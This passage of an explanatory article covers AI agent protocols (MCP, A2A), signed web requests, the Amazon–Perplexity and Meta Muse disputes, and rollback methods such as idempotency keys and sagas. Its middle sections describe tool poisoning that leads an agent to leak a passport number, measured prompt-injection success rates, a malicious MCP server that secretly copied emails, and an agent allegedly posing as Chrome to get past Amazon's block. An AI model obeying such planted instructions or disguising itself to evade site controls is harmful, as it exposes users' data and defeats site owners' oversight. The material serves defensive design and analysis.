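
Short certificate lifetimes make replacement easier. More than 99% of current certificates that depend on an affected CA will expire before Chrome's deadline, according to El Destape's *El cambio de seguridad de Chrome que podría mostrar alertas*, so most sites can switch at their next renewal. Keys built into hardware are harder to change. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reported a 2 December warning from the US National Security Agency that some may be impossible to update after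 purchase. These could include the keys that chips use for attestation.

Post-quantum signatures are also much larger. Cloudflare's *Keeping the Internet fast and secure* (2025) lists 2,420 bytes for one type and 64 for a common signature today. If an agent presents four signed grants of authority, the signatures alone would grow from 256 bytes to 9,680, which is more than many web servers accept in one header line by default. Browser makers plan to avoid some of this growth on the web with Merkle Tree Certificates, which replace most of the signatures with short proofs that a certificate is in a public log. Designers of agent protocols could leave room for larger signatures or use similar proofs.

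One change of algorithm may not be enough. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme not yet in use. On 30 November, Anthropic said that further work had made it somewhat less confident in the long-term security of two adopted standards, although it had no practical attack, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Some experts recommend combining different systems. An agent could sign each message with two algorithms, so a forger would have to break both.

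This works only if the counterparty requires both signatures. If it still accepts the old one alone, a forger can leave out the new one. Google can set a deadline for websites because few site owners can accept a full-page warning in Chrome. No company has that power over every agent and counterparty, so agent protocols need their own rules for retiring an algorithm.

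## How agents exchange messages with tools and with each other

A certificate helps an agent decide whom to deal with, but the two sides also need a common message format. There are still many competing schemes for identifying agents. For messages, developers have largely settled on MCP for tool use and A2A for handing work to other agents, according to *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026).

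### Calling a tool with MCP

Suppose the Dublin traveller's agent needs a weather forecast. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, in this case a weather service. The client is the part of the agent's software that exchanges messages with the server. The model chooses a tool, and the client sends the request.

The client sends its requests over HTTPS. Previously, the client and server first completed a handshake and opened a session, but Model Context Protocol (2026) removed both steps in its July release. Each request now includes the protocol version, the client's name and the features the client supports. The client can first query the server for what it supports, but it doesn't have to.

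To find out which tools a server offers, the client sends a tools/list request. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema defining the inputs it accepts. The sample list in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) includes a tool named get_weather, which takes one text input, the location. The client may reuse this list for five minutes.

**Calling one.** The model reads the descriptions and picks a tool, and the client sends the call, shown here without its version label:

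```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_weather",
            "arguments": {"location": "New York"}},
 "id": 2}
```

**Receiving the result.** The reply has the same number, so the client can match it to the request. Shortened a little, it looks like this:

```json
{"id": 2,
 "result": {"isError": false,
            "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Temperature: 72°F"}]}}
```

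The client then adds the text to the model's input. Errors also go to the model as text. For example, if an agent requests a flight on a past date, the server can return an error saying that the date must be in the future, and the model can try again. A server may also request something from the user, such as a confirmation. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. The database company Supabase plans to use this to show users what a new project will cost before creating it.

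### Delegating a task with A2A

A weather tool does one well-defined job, but booking a flight may take several questions and an hour's work. A traveller's agent might pass the booking to an agent at a travel agency.

It first fetches the agency's agent card, a file at a standard location on the agency's website. The card lists the agent's skills, the addresses and message formats it accepts, and how to log in. The traveller's agent then sends a message. Without a few of its fields, the sample in A2A's specification reads:

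```json
{"message": {"messageId": "msg-1",
             "parts": [{"text": "Book me a flight"}]}}
```

The agency's agent opens a task and replies with its number and status:

```json
{"task": {"id": "task-uuid",
          "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED"}}}
```

The full reply also asks where the flight should start and end. The traveller's agent answers in a second message with the same task number, and the work continues. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, counts nine possible states, one of which is only a placeholder. The other eight fall into three groups:

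| State | Where the task stands | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted, working | In progress | Wait, or ask to cancel |
| Input required, authorisation required | Paused | Supply what is missing |
| Completed, failed, cancelled, rejected | Over | Start a new task if needed |

The client can follow a long task by checking its status repeatedly, holding a connection open for updates, or giving the agency a web address to notify. By default, the client's first call waits until the task ends or pauses. As Ghumare notes, that suits a five-second answer but not a twenty-minute job. The agency returns the finished product, such as a ticket, as an "artifact".

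The agency's agent may use an airline's MCP server to find the seat, but the traveller's agent doesn't see this. A2A lets agents work together without revealing their plans, memory or tools. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this suits companies that want to keep their systems private, but makes it harder to find faults, verify work and assign liability.

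### How far the comparison with TCP/IP goes

A shared protocol saves developers from writing a separate connector for every pair of systems. Connecting 100 kinds of agent to 1,000 tools could take 100,000 connectors, but only 1,100 if each agent and each tool has one connector to the protocol. TCP/IP saved developers the same kind of work when they connected computers of different makes.

But MCP and A2A don't replace TCP/IP. Over a network, they run on top of it:

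| Layer | What it acts on |
|---|---|
| IP | The destination address |
| TCP | The numbering of the bytes |
| TLS | Keys, and whether anyone has altered the data |
| HTTP | The kind of request and the web address |
| JSON-RPC | The name of the procedure, its inputs and the number of the request |
| MCP or A2A | The tools on offer, or the task and its state |
| The agent's model | The meaning of the text |

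JSON-RPC is a simple format for asking another program to run a named procedure. MCP requires it, while A2A also allows two alternatives. MCP can connect an agent to a tool on the same machine without a network.

In this stack, MCP and A2A are closer to HTTP than to TCP or IP. TCP delivers bytes the same way whether they encode a booking or are random. An MCP tool description explains what the tool is for, and an A2A message explains what somebody wants done. The protocols standardise the fields around that text but leave the model to interpret it.

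MCP's July release brought the protocol closer to the internet's design in one respect. Under Clark's principle of fate-sharing, the hosts kept the record of each conversation, so any gateway could fail without losing it. Similarly, an MCP server no longer has to keep a record of a client between requests, and any copy of the server can answer the next one. If an agent is filling a shopping basket, the server stores the contents and gives the model a basket number to include in later calls. Unlike TCP software, which tracks its bytes by fixed rules, a language model could lose the number or confuse two baskets.

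### Messages that take control of the reader

Agent messaging differs from TCP/IP mainly in what the receiver does with a message. A packet's payload doesn't change where a router sends it, but an agent may act on any text it reads, including a tool's description, a result, an error message or another agent's card.

Suppose the weather tool's description also includes an instruction to look up the traveller's passport number and add it to the location. The resulting request is still valid, because the schema only requires the location to be text, and "New York" followed by a passport number is text. TLS doesn't prevent the theft, because it protects the message only in transit and the thief is the recipient. This is tool poisoning, a form of prompt injection in which the hostile instructions are in a tool's description. The model reads the whole list of tools before choosing one, so a poisoned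 description can work even if the agent never calls that tool.

A language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text. Training can make it favour the right instructions but can't guarantee that it will. Databases had a similar problem when programs mixed commands and customers' data in one string, and programmers largely solved it by sending the two separately. Under MCP, clients should distrust a server's labels for its tools, such as a claim that a tool only reads data, unless they trust the server. But the model still has to read the tools' descriptions to choose one.

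In *MCPTox* (2025), Zhiqiang Wang and colleagues measured how often poisoned tool descriptions made agents misuse legitimate tools. They used 45 working MCP servers and 353 of their tools, and ran 1,312 test cases against 20 agents, each built on a different model or setting. The attack succeeded in 72.8% of cases with OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. More capable models were often more vulnerable because they followed instructions better.

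*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports a much lower rate from a public competition. Participants made 1.8 million prompt injection attempts against 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3.3%. The two rates measure different things because Wang's team ran a fixed set of prepared attacks, while the competition counted every attempt, including failed experiments.

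Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so neither figure describes current agents. The competition still shows why a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. Many attackers can easily make that many, for instance by posting 100 hotel reviews.

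### The Postmark email server

A malicious tool can cause harm without fooling the model. An unofficial MCP server let agents send email through Postmark, an email service for businesses. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the server built up trust over 15 versions before a hidden change began sending blind copies of users' emails to an outside server.

If an agent had used the server to email a customer, the customer would have received the email. The server's code, which the model couldn't see, made the stolen copies. Checking the tool's description for hostile instructions would probably have found nothing, because the copying worked without being mentioned there.

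The server's good record made the problem worse, because users had less reason to inspect the next version. They could have protected themselves by installing only reviewed versions, but reviewing every update takes work and delays security fixes.

### Who can tell whether the task was done as meant

Saltzer and colleagues argued that a network can't fully provide a function that depends on information only the ends have. Checking whether an agent did what its principal meant is such a function. If a traveller wants to go to San Jose in California and a travel agency's agent books a flight to San José in Costa Rica, the task still ends in the state "completed", and every system along the way handles a valid request and a normal reply. Only the traveller's side has the information about which city was intended.

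In the 1984 file transfer, the two ends compared checksums. The traveller's software can check part of what the traveller meant, although no checksum exists for intent. Before paying, it could compare the airport code, dates and price with what the traveller entered. A person would still need to judge whether a hotel meets a request for "a quiet hotel".

Gateways between the agent and its tools can catch other problems. An employer might send all its agents' MCP traffic through one. Since July, each MCP request over HTTP has included the method and tool names in its headers, so a gateway can block a payment tool or limit how often an agent calls it without reading the rest of the message. A server can also have the client copy chosen inputs into the headers. If a hotel did this with the price, a gateway could refuse any booking above 300 euros, but it still couldn't check whether the booking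 was for the San Jose the traveller wanted.

A gateway has to decrypt and read the whole message to check it for hostile instructions. Saltzer and colleagues raised a similar objection to encryption by the network. Headers can also reveal too much, because every gateway on the route can read them, so the Model Context Protocol's guidance is to keep passwords and personal information out of them.

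Filters for hostile text also miss some. If a filter stops 90% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the 3.3% success rate falls to 0.33%. An attacker with 100 tries would then have about a 28% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 97%, but with 1,000 tries the chance rises to about 96%. Lost packets are easier to recover from, because the sender can transmit them again but can't take back a passport number that a thief already has.

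The case for checks outside the agent is nonetheless stronger than the case was for checks inside the early network. The end-to-end argument depends on the endpoint performing the final check properly, but a hijacked agent may skip the check or report that nothing is wrong. A gateway that compares tool names with a list has no language model for an attacker to manipulate. In the Postmark case, a check outside the agent, on emails leaving the MCP server, could have detected an extra recipient that the agent had never requested.

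Xiong and colleagues note that an MCP tool's description and schema describe what the tool does and how to call it, but not whether a particular call is authorised, safe in the circumstances or within company policy. They therefore recommend controls in the host, the application that runs the agent. Model Context Protocol also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the client show the inputs before sending them. A traveller who saw a passport number in a weather request would have a good chance of stopping the theft.

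These controls are on the principal's side but outside the model, which suggests that the end point is better defined as the person together with ordinary software that hostile text can't manipulate. The model should then count as one of the parts that need checking. Bucknall and colleagues observe that MCP leaves most of this work to developers and users. Its specification requires users to understand all the data access they approve, which is a lot to expect of someone using an agent for an ordinary task such as booking a holiday.

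### Should agents first agree on meaning?

Some engineers want the protocols themselves to prevent misunderstandings such as the one over San Jose. In *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025), Fleming and colleagues at Cisco, which makes network equipment, propose two layers above the seven in the standard textbook model of a network:

- Layer 8, for communication, would standardise the outer structure of messages and label each one by its purpose, such as a request or a statement of fact. It would build on protocols like MCP.
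- Layer 9, for meaning, doesn't exist yet. Agents would use it to find or negotiate a "shared context", a formal list of the concepts, tasks and inputs they will use, and then fix it for the rest of the exchange.

Before discussing flights, the two agents might agree that a destination is always a three-letter airport code. San Jose, California, would then be SJC, and San José, Costa Rica, would be SJO. If the agency's agent had only the city's name, it would have to ask which one was meant.

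Parts of this plan are open to a criticism made of agent languages in the 1990s. Those languages also labelled messages as requests or statements, and defined the labels by what the sender believed and intended. In *Agent Communication Languages* (1998), the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that outsiders can't inspect an agent's beliefs, so nobody could test whether it was using the language correctly. Singh preferred definitions based on public commitments. A shared list of terms is easier to check than an agent's beliefs, since both sides can read it, but a dishonest agent can still use those terms to lie.

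In *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, Morabito and Tatipamula (2026) want agents to share meanings but warn against standardising abstractions before anyone understands their long-term effects. Models, prompts and tool interfaces change within days or weeks, while a protocol in wide use is very hard to replace. They are mainly concerned with robots, vehicles and medical devices that stay in service for years. A travel company can update its software much faster, but to replace a shared protocol it would still need every agency and airline to change too.

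A2A already has a more modest option, which lets developers publish an extension that defines extra fields for a particular subject. An agent's card lists the extensions it supports. In one of the specification's samples, an agent asks for restaurants "near me" and attaches a latitude and longitude. An agent that doesn't support an optional extension can ignore it. Airlines could agree on airport codes this way without waiting for everyone else to adopt a new layer.

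Precise fields would also give attackers less room to insert instructions, whichever method supplies the fields. A field that accepts only a three-letter code can't hold instructions to steal a passport number. Hotel reviews, emails and most web pages can't be reduced to such fields, so agents would still have to read a great deal of untrusted text.

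## How websites recognise, admit or refuse agents

MCP and A2A work only where a business has built an interface for agents to connect to. Most businesses haven't, so an agent booking a room often uses the same web pages and forms as a person. The site's owner may want to treat agents differently from people, or keep them out.

### A separate entrance

An agent channel is an interface or route that keeps agents' traffic to a service apart from other traffic. The Lisbon hotel could build one in software, such as an MCP server that only agents use. Chan and colleagues also suggest channels in the network itself, for instance by giving agents their own block of IP addresses. They compare the idea to the guest network on a Wi-Fi router, which restricts what unfamiliar devices can do. With a channel, the hotel could:

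- set separate rules, such as a one-hour wait before it charges for a room that an agent has booked
- monitor agents' bookings separately, which would also help economists if many services did it
- close the channel if a malicious prompt began spreading from agent to agent, while people went on booking
- send agents plain data in place of web pages, which leaves fewer places to hide a prompt injection
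- require an agent ID.

All of this depends on agents using the channel. Chan and colleagues propose attracting them with simpler interfaces and higher rate limits, which cap how many requests a visitor can make in a given time. They warned in 2025 that these incentives could weaken as agents got better at using sites made for people. That is now happening, and the two agents that Amazon has fought hardest to keep out both shop on its ordinary site. A site has to recognise such agents before it can steer them into a channel or shut them out during an attack.

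### From a posted notice to a signature

The weakest method is robots.txt, a text file in which a site lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. It dates from 1994, when the visitors were mostly search engines' crawlers, programs that collect pages for an index. A hotel that wanted one company's agent to stay away from its booking pages would write:

```
User-agent: ExampleShopper
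Disallow: /booking/
```

A site's robots.txt file is only a request. It relies on each visiting program to read it, find its own name and obey, so the site doesn't recognise anyone. Companies that run large search engines usually comply, since their crawlers visit the same sites for years and they want to keep that access. Some companies don't apply the file to software that fetches pages at a user's request, which is much of what agents do.

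**Self-declared labels.** Browsers normally send a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. Amazon's terms now require agents to identify themselves with a text snippet in their HTTP requests, according to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine. The piece compares this to asking people to state their name at an unmonitored door. Anyone can send any text, so an agent that sends a normal browser's label is hard to spot. Search Engine Journal notes that visits by AI browsers often look the same as visits by a regular browser.

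Labels also become less informative when sites use them to turn visitors away. In the 1990s, some sites sent their newer pages only to Netscape's browser, whose label began with "Mozilla". Microsoft put the same word in Internet Explorer's label to get those pages, and Chrome's label still begins with it.

**Behaviour tests** don't rely on the visitor's honesty. A site can set a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, or watch for visitors who click faster than a person could. Chan and colleagues consider CAPTCHAs unreliable, and an agent can pass a speed test by slowing down. These tests also flag some people by mistake. Suppose agents make 2% of a shop's visits, and a test flags 90% of them but also 1% of human visitors. Out of 10,000 visits, it would flag 180 agents and 98 people, so more than a third of the flagged visits would be human.

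**Signed requests** are the strongest of the four. HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard from 2024, lets software sign chosen parts of a web request. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is working out how crawlers and agents should use it. If a travel company's agent visits the hotel's site, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The travel company publishes its public key at a standard location on its own website, travel.example.
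2. The agent's software adds three headers to its request. One points to travel.example. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, which key made it, and when it expires. The third contains the signature.
3. The hotel fetches the public key, or uses a copy it already has, and checks the signature against the request it received.
4. The hotel checks the expiry time. If the request includes a random number, the hotel can also refuse a number it has seen before, so that nobody can reuse a copied signature.
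5. The hotel looks up travel.example in its own rules and decides whether to admit the agent, limit it or refuse it.

A valid signature shows that the holder of travel.example's private key signed the request, so a stranger can't impersonate the company as they could if it identified itself only with a text label. The signature also covers the name of the site receiving the request, so the hotel can't reuse it to pose as the travel company to an airline.

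The signature doesn't prove that a user asked for the booking, or which user. Trusted Agent Delegation, the Cloudflare-backed proposal, would add that information. As with Ana's hotel agent, the signature also stays valid if someone hijacks the agent. If it covers only the site's name and not the contents of the form, it isn't evidence of what the agent ordered.

Signing also works better for admitting agents than for catching them. People's browsers don't sign their requests, so an unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent that doesn't sign. Signing is harder for agents that run on users' own computers, because a private key inside software that anyone can download won't stay private for long. The company that makes the agent would have to sign each request on its own servers or give each copy its own key.

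### Amazon and Perplexity

Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, is one such program. It runs on the user's computer and includes an optional assistant that can shop. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next.

Amazon and Perplexity had already argued about agents before Comet. Perplexity had placed orders through Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Amazon (2025) wrote in a letter to Perplexity that the company had agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of the store until the two agreed on terms. Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version that evaded it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon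 also alleges that Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how Comet identified itself to get past the block.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a federal judge said the case was close but ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon. An appeals court suspended the order, then cancelled it on 4 August.

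The main question in the appeal was who had gained access to Amazon's computers. The CFAA applies to "whoever" does so without authorisation. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the court that "whoever" means a person, and that the assistant is only a tool. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so it was the user who gained access. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for using Comet. They found the evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

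In 2016 the same court had ruled the other way, holding a company called Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had agreed. Smith pointed out that the judges had assumed, without discussion, that Power Ventures was the one gaining access.

The August ruling covers only the meaning of "access" in the two laws, on the facts then before the court. The judges didn't decide whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission or could be liable on other grounds, and they left Amazon free to restrict agents through its terms of service.

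On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). In the latest decision, reported on 1 December, the trial judge cut some of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling doesn't settle those claims, because it left open what would follow if new facts showed that Perplexity had more control over the assistant.

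### Amazon and Meta's Muse

On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop, fill in forms and send emails. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of 20 September. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice saying that an unauthorised agent was violating terms they had agreed to.

Amazon says that Meta never told it that Muse would use the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. According to Constantin, Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personal recommendations on its pages, so customers see products chosen without regard to their shopping history.

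Meta had addressed the point about login details when it launched Muse, saying that passwords and payment details go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that, according to Meta, Muse also asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, and a second agent called Sentinel approves anything Muse sends online. These measures address theft and mistakes, but they don't identify the agent to Amazon. Meta didn't respond to several news organisations that asked about the block.

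In September, Amazon said it was in direct talks with Meta and declined to comment on whether it might sue. A lawsuit could turn out differently from the one over Comet. Meta says that Muse runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. If Meta owns the real computer, Meta's equipment contacts Amazon's servers, whereas Perplexity's equipment did not, on the facts before the appeals court.

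### Whether an agent deserves its user's access

Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. In its request for a rehearing, Amazon argued that website owners are entitled to guard against "rogue actions and unintended consequences" and are best placed to do so (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). Site owners bear some of the cost when an agent goes wrong, for example in returns and disputed payments. Search Engine Journal also reports that Brave, a rival browser maker, found a flaw in Comet that could let a prompt injection expose data in the user's other open tabs.

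Perplexity compares Comet with Apple's browser Safari, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details. On this view, the agent is part of the customer's own equipment, and a shop should no more choose it than choose the customer's browser. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) supported Perplexity on behalf of that digital rights group, the browser maker Mozilla and others. They warned that if hacking law let a site block Comet, the law could also let sites forbid password managers and the screen readers that blind people use. Researchers who test websites for discrimination also rely on automated visits.

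They also argued that refusing agents can protect a business from competition. An agent can compare prices across many shops, while Amazon's assistant, Rufus, covered only products sold on Amazon. As a precedent, they cited an estimate that airlines' resistance to fare comparison services cost consumers $7.3 billion a year. Advertising gives Amazon another reason to prefer human visitors. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quoted Perplexity's remark that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's ads.

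Comparing an agent to a browser is apt when it makes one purchase for one customer, since the shop gets the same order either way. The comparison is less apt when an agent makes thousands of searches, or when hidden text on another site has hijacked it. Neither problem requires a ban on all agents. A shop can limit searches per account, whoever is using it. Hijacking is a better reason to want agents to identify themselves, because a shop that knows it is dealing with an agent can ask the customer to confirm before it takes payment.

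Labelling an agent makes it easy to ban. Smith described the missing user-agent string as the core of the dispute, and noted that including one would have let Amazon block the assistant. An agent maker that expects a ban has the same reason to disguise its product that Microsoft had in the 1990s. Agent makers are more likely to label their agents honestly if sites give labelled agents something in return, such as the higher rate limits that Chan and colleagues suggest.

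Another worry is that a few large companies will decide which agents can work at all. Chaffer, in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, accepts that agents must identify themselves but wants them to use credentials that work everywhere rather than each platform's own system. Users would then decide whom an agent acts for, and platforms would decide where it may go. Chaffer warns that even an agent that identifies itself perfectly and has clear authority from its user can be useless if the main services won't admit it.

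Amazon is in a strong position because it runs a huge shop and makes shopping agents. One agent, Buy for Me, buys from other companies' sites. Digital Trends reports Amazon as saying that the agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out. That is more open than Muse, but Buy for Me still includes every brand that hasn't opted out, even though Amazon criticises Meta for not asking first.

Signed requests would help a start-up prove that it made an agent, but each site would still have to decide whether to admit that agent. Meta can negotiate directly with Amazon, but a start-up can't do the same with thousands of hotels, and most hotels have no time to assess start-ups. Hotels will probably rely on a ready-made list, such as Cloudflare's list of verified agents.

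### What the internet's openness supports

The internet delivers packets regardless of who sent them or why. This gives agent makers a good argument against a broadband provider that decided to block Comet, but a weak one against Amazon, because delivery of a request has never obliged the recipient to grant it. Websites have long used passwords, paywalls and blocks on particular addresses. The end-to-end argument also supports letting websites decide which requests to grant, because a website is one of the ends and has information that the network lacks, such as whether a visitor has paid.

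Equal access is supported more by the web's customs than by the network's design, and no protocol has enforced it. Sites have mostly sent their pages to any browser that requested them, leaving the user's software to enlarge the text, read it aloud or hide the advertisements. Developers could launch a new browser without getting permission from every site. This custom lasted partly because most site owners wanted as many visitors as possible, but owners who earn money from people looking at their pages have less reason to extend it to agents.

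The same history lends some support to the fear of gatekeepers. When each site decides for itself which agents to admit, an agent that one shop refuses can try another. If most sites used the same company's list, that company could exclude an agent from a large part of the web, much as a network could if it filtered traffic by sender. Letting websites set their own terms wouldn't prevent this, because each site would have chosen the list freely. Published criteria for joining the list and a way to appeal a refusal would help a new agent maker more than the internet's tradition of openness would.

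## Undoing an agent's actions

Once a hotel's website lets agents book rooms, some of their bookings will be mistakes. Cancelling those bookings requires a different method from the one TCP uses to repair errors on the internet. TCP routinely repairs errors without users noticing by sending a message again, but sending a booking request again would not cancel the booking.

### How TCP recovers from errors

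Suppose a booking form is 3,000 bytes long and TCP sends it in three segments of 1,000 bytes, numbering the bytes from 1. (A real connection starts from a number that is hard to guess.)

1. The sender adds a checksum to each segment, puts a copy of the segment in a queue and starts a timer.
2. The receiver recomputes each checksum and discards any segment that doesn't match.
3. The receiver acknowledges what it has by giving the number of the next byte it expects. If the second segment goes missing, that number stays at 1,001 even after the third segment arrives.
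4. When the timer runs out, the sender transmits its copy of the second segment. The receiver now has the whole form and asks for byte 3,001, and the sender deletes its copies.

The queue and timer were already in the 1981 standard, which Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia reproduces. If only the acknowledgement is lost, the sender resends bytes that have already arrived. The receiver recognises their numbers and discards them, so the sender never needs to know whether the data or the acknowledgement was lost.

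This works because the sender still has an exact copy, the receiver can recognise a duplicate, and a duplicate has no effect. The current standard, edited by Eddy, also assumes that a segment survives in the network for no more than two minutes, so the two machines don't have to remember old sequence numbers for long.

TCP repairs delivery but undoes nothing. Once the hotel's software has read the form, TCP has no message that takes it back.

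### One booking, two rooms

An agent submits a hotel's booking form, and the hotel's software reserves a room, charges the card and sends a confirmation. The connection fails before the confirmation arrives, and after 30 seconds the agent stops waiting. It can't tell whether the hotel never received the request or booked the room but the confirmation was lost. It submits the form again over a new connection, and the hotel books a second room.

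TCP worked correctly throughout. The second form travelled on a new connection with new byte numbers, so TCP could not identify it as a duplicate. Saltzer and colleagues explained in 1984 that a network can suppress the duplicates it creates, but only the application can recognise when it has repeated its own request.

Programmers solve this with an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a named file is idempotent, but booking "a room" is not. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, an IETF draft, describe a standard way to make such requests safe to repeat. The client picks a random value and sends it with the request:

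```
Idempotency-Key: "8e03978e-40d5-43e8-bc93-6894a57f9324"
```

The hotel remembers the key and responds according to what it has seen before:

| What arrives | What the hotel should do |
|---|---|
| A new key | Make the booking |
| A known key with the same form, after the booking is complete | Confirm the existing booking |
| A known key with the same form, while the booking is in progress | Report a conflict |
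| A known key with a different form | Refuse the request |

The idempotency key lets a server recognise a duplicate booking request, much as byte numbers let a TCP receiver recognise duplicate data. Stripe, Adyen, PayPal and other payment companies already use their own versions. But Jena and colleagues warn that a client can't assume a server will honour the key unless the client knows that server's rules. An agent that fills in an ordinary web page usually has nowhere to put the key.

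Language models complicate retries. If the model writes the second request from scratch, its software may attach a new key, and the hotel will book another room. If the software reuses the key but the model has reworded a note about late arrival, the hotel may refuse the request because the form has changed. The software should therefore create one key for each intended purchase, save the key and the form before sending them, and resend both unchanged when retrying. The hotel also has to store keys for much longer than TCP's two minutes, because an agent may resume an interrupted task the next day.

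A task identifier can serve the same purpose if the sender chooses it. In A2A, the agent doing the work assigns the task identifier, so a client that never received the reply doesn't have it. But the client chooses the identifier for its message, and that agent can use it to detect a repeat. A client that has the task identifier can check the task's status before ordering again.

### Retrying, restoring and compensating

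An idempotency key prevents the second room but can't remove one that already exists. Engineers have several methods for recovering from errors, and their names are easy to confuse:

| Term | Meaning | In the hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Repeating a request that may have failed | The agent sends the form again with the same key |
| Restoring a saved state | Replacing current data with an earlier copy | The hotel reloads last night's copy of its bookings |
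| Database transaction | A group of changes that a database makes all together or not at all | The hotel marks the room as taken and records the guest, or does neither |
| Compensation | A new action that offsets an earlier one | The agent cancels the second room and the hotel refunds it |
| Rollback | Voiding or undoing an agent's action, by any method | Any of the above except a retry |

Database engineers use "rollback" more narrowly, for abandoning a transaction before it is final. The database can discard the changes at that stage because nobody else has relied on them. Committing the transaction makes the changes permanent, so the database can no longer discard them. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested an MCP tool that committed each database update before it replied, so their later rollback command had no open transaction to abandon.

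In principle, a single transaction could cover a flight and a hotel. A coordinator would ask the airline and the hotel to set aside a seat and a room, then tell both to commit or both to cancel. Each company would have to hold its seat or room until the coordinator decided, even if the coordinator crashed, and few hotels would accept this from a stranger's agent.

### A trip that fails at the fourth step

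Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative in 1987, which they called a saga. It splits a long job into small transactions *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, *T*<sub>*n*</sub>, each of which becomes final straight away. Each one except the last has a compensating transaction, *C*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub> and so on. The system guarantees that either the whole job finishes or, if the step after *T*<sub>*j*</sub> fails, it runs

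*T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, *T*<sub>*j*</sub>, *C*<sub>*j*</sub>, …, *C*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>1</sub>.

Suppose the Dublin traveller's agent arranges the Lisbon conference trip in five steps, and the hotel turns out to be full:

| Step | Price | Compensation | Cost of compensating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Book the flight | 240 euros | Cancel it | 60 euros |
| 2. Register for the conference | 180 euros | Withdraw | 20 euros |
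| 3. Book an airport taxi | 30 euros | Cancel it | Nothing |
| 4. Book the hotel | 400 euros | None needed, because the step failed | Nothing |
| 5. Email the itinerary to colleagues | Nothing | None needed, because the step never ran | Nothing |

The agent cancels the taxi, then withdraws from the conference, then cancels the flight. It gets back 370 of the 450 euros it paid, so the traveller loses 80 euros and has no trip. Compensation also doesn't help bystanders. If the agent briefly held the last conference place, someone else may have been turned away and made other plans.

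The order of the steps affects the cost. If the hotel is full one time in ten, this order loses an average of 8 euros per trip. Booking a hotel with free cancellation first would avoid that loss. The email belongs at the end because the agent can't take it back.

Finishing a job often takes less work than undoing it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that first retries a step if the error looks temporary, then asks the model for an alternative, and compensates only if both fail. Here the agent has 450 euros left of its 900-euro budget, so it could look for another hotel. If the software must compensate, it undoes dependent actions before the ones they depend on. For example, it would cancel a taxi timed to meet the flight before the flight itself.

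Ordinary business software already uses sagas, which suit it because a programmer knows the steps in advance and writes a compensation for each. An agent, however, chooses many of its steps as it works. SagaLLM, which Chang and Geng introduced in 2025, has a language model write the compensations when it plans the job. *POLAR* (2026) objects that people can review such a recovery path only after the agent has acted. It proposes working out the undo sequence beforehand from a formal map of how actions relate, so that software can block an action that can't be adequately undone.

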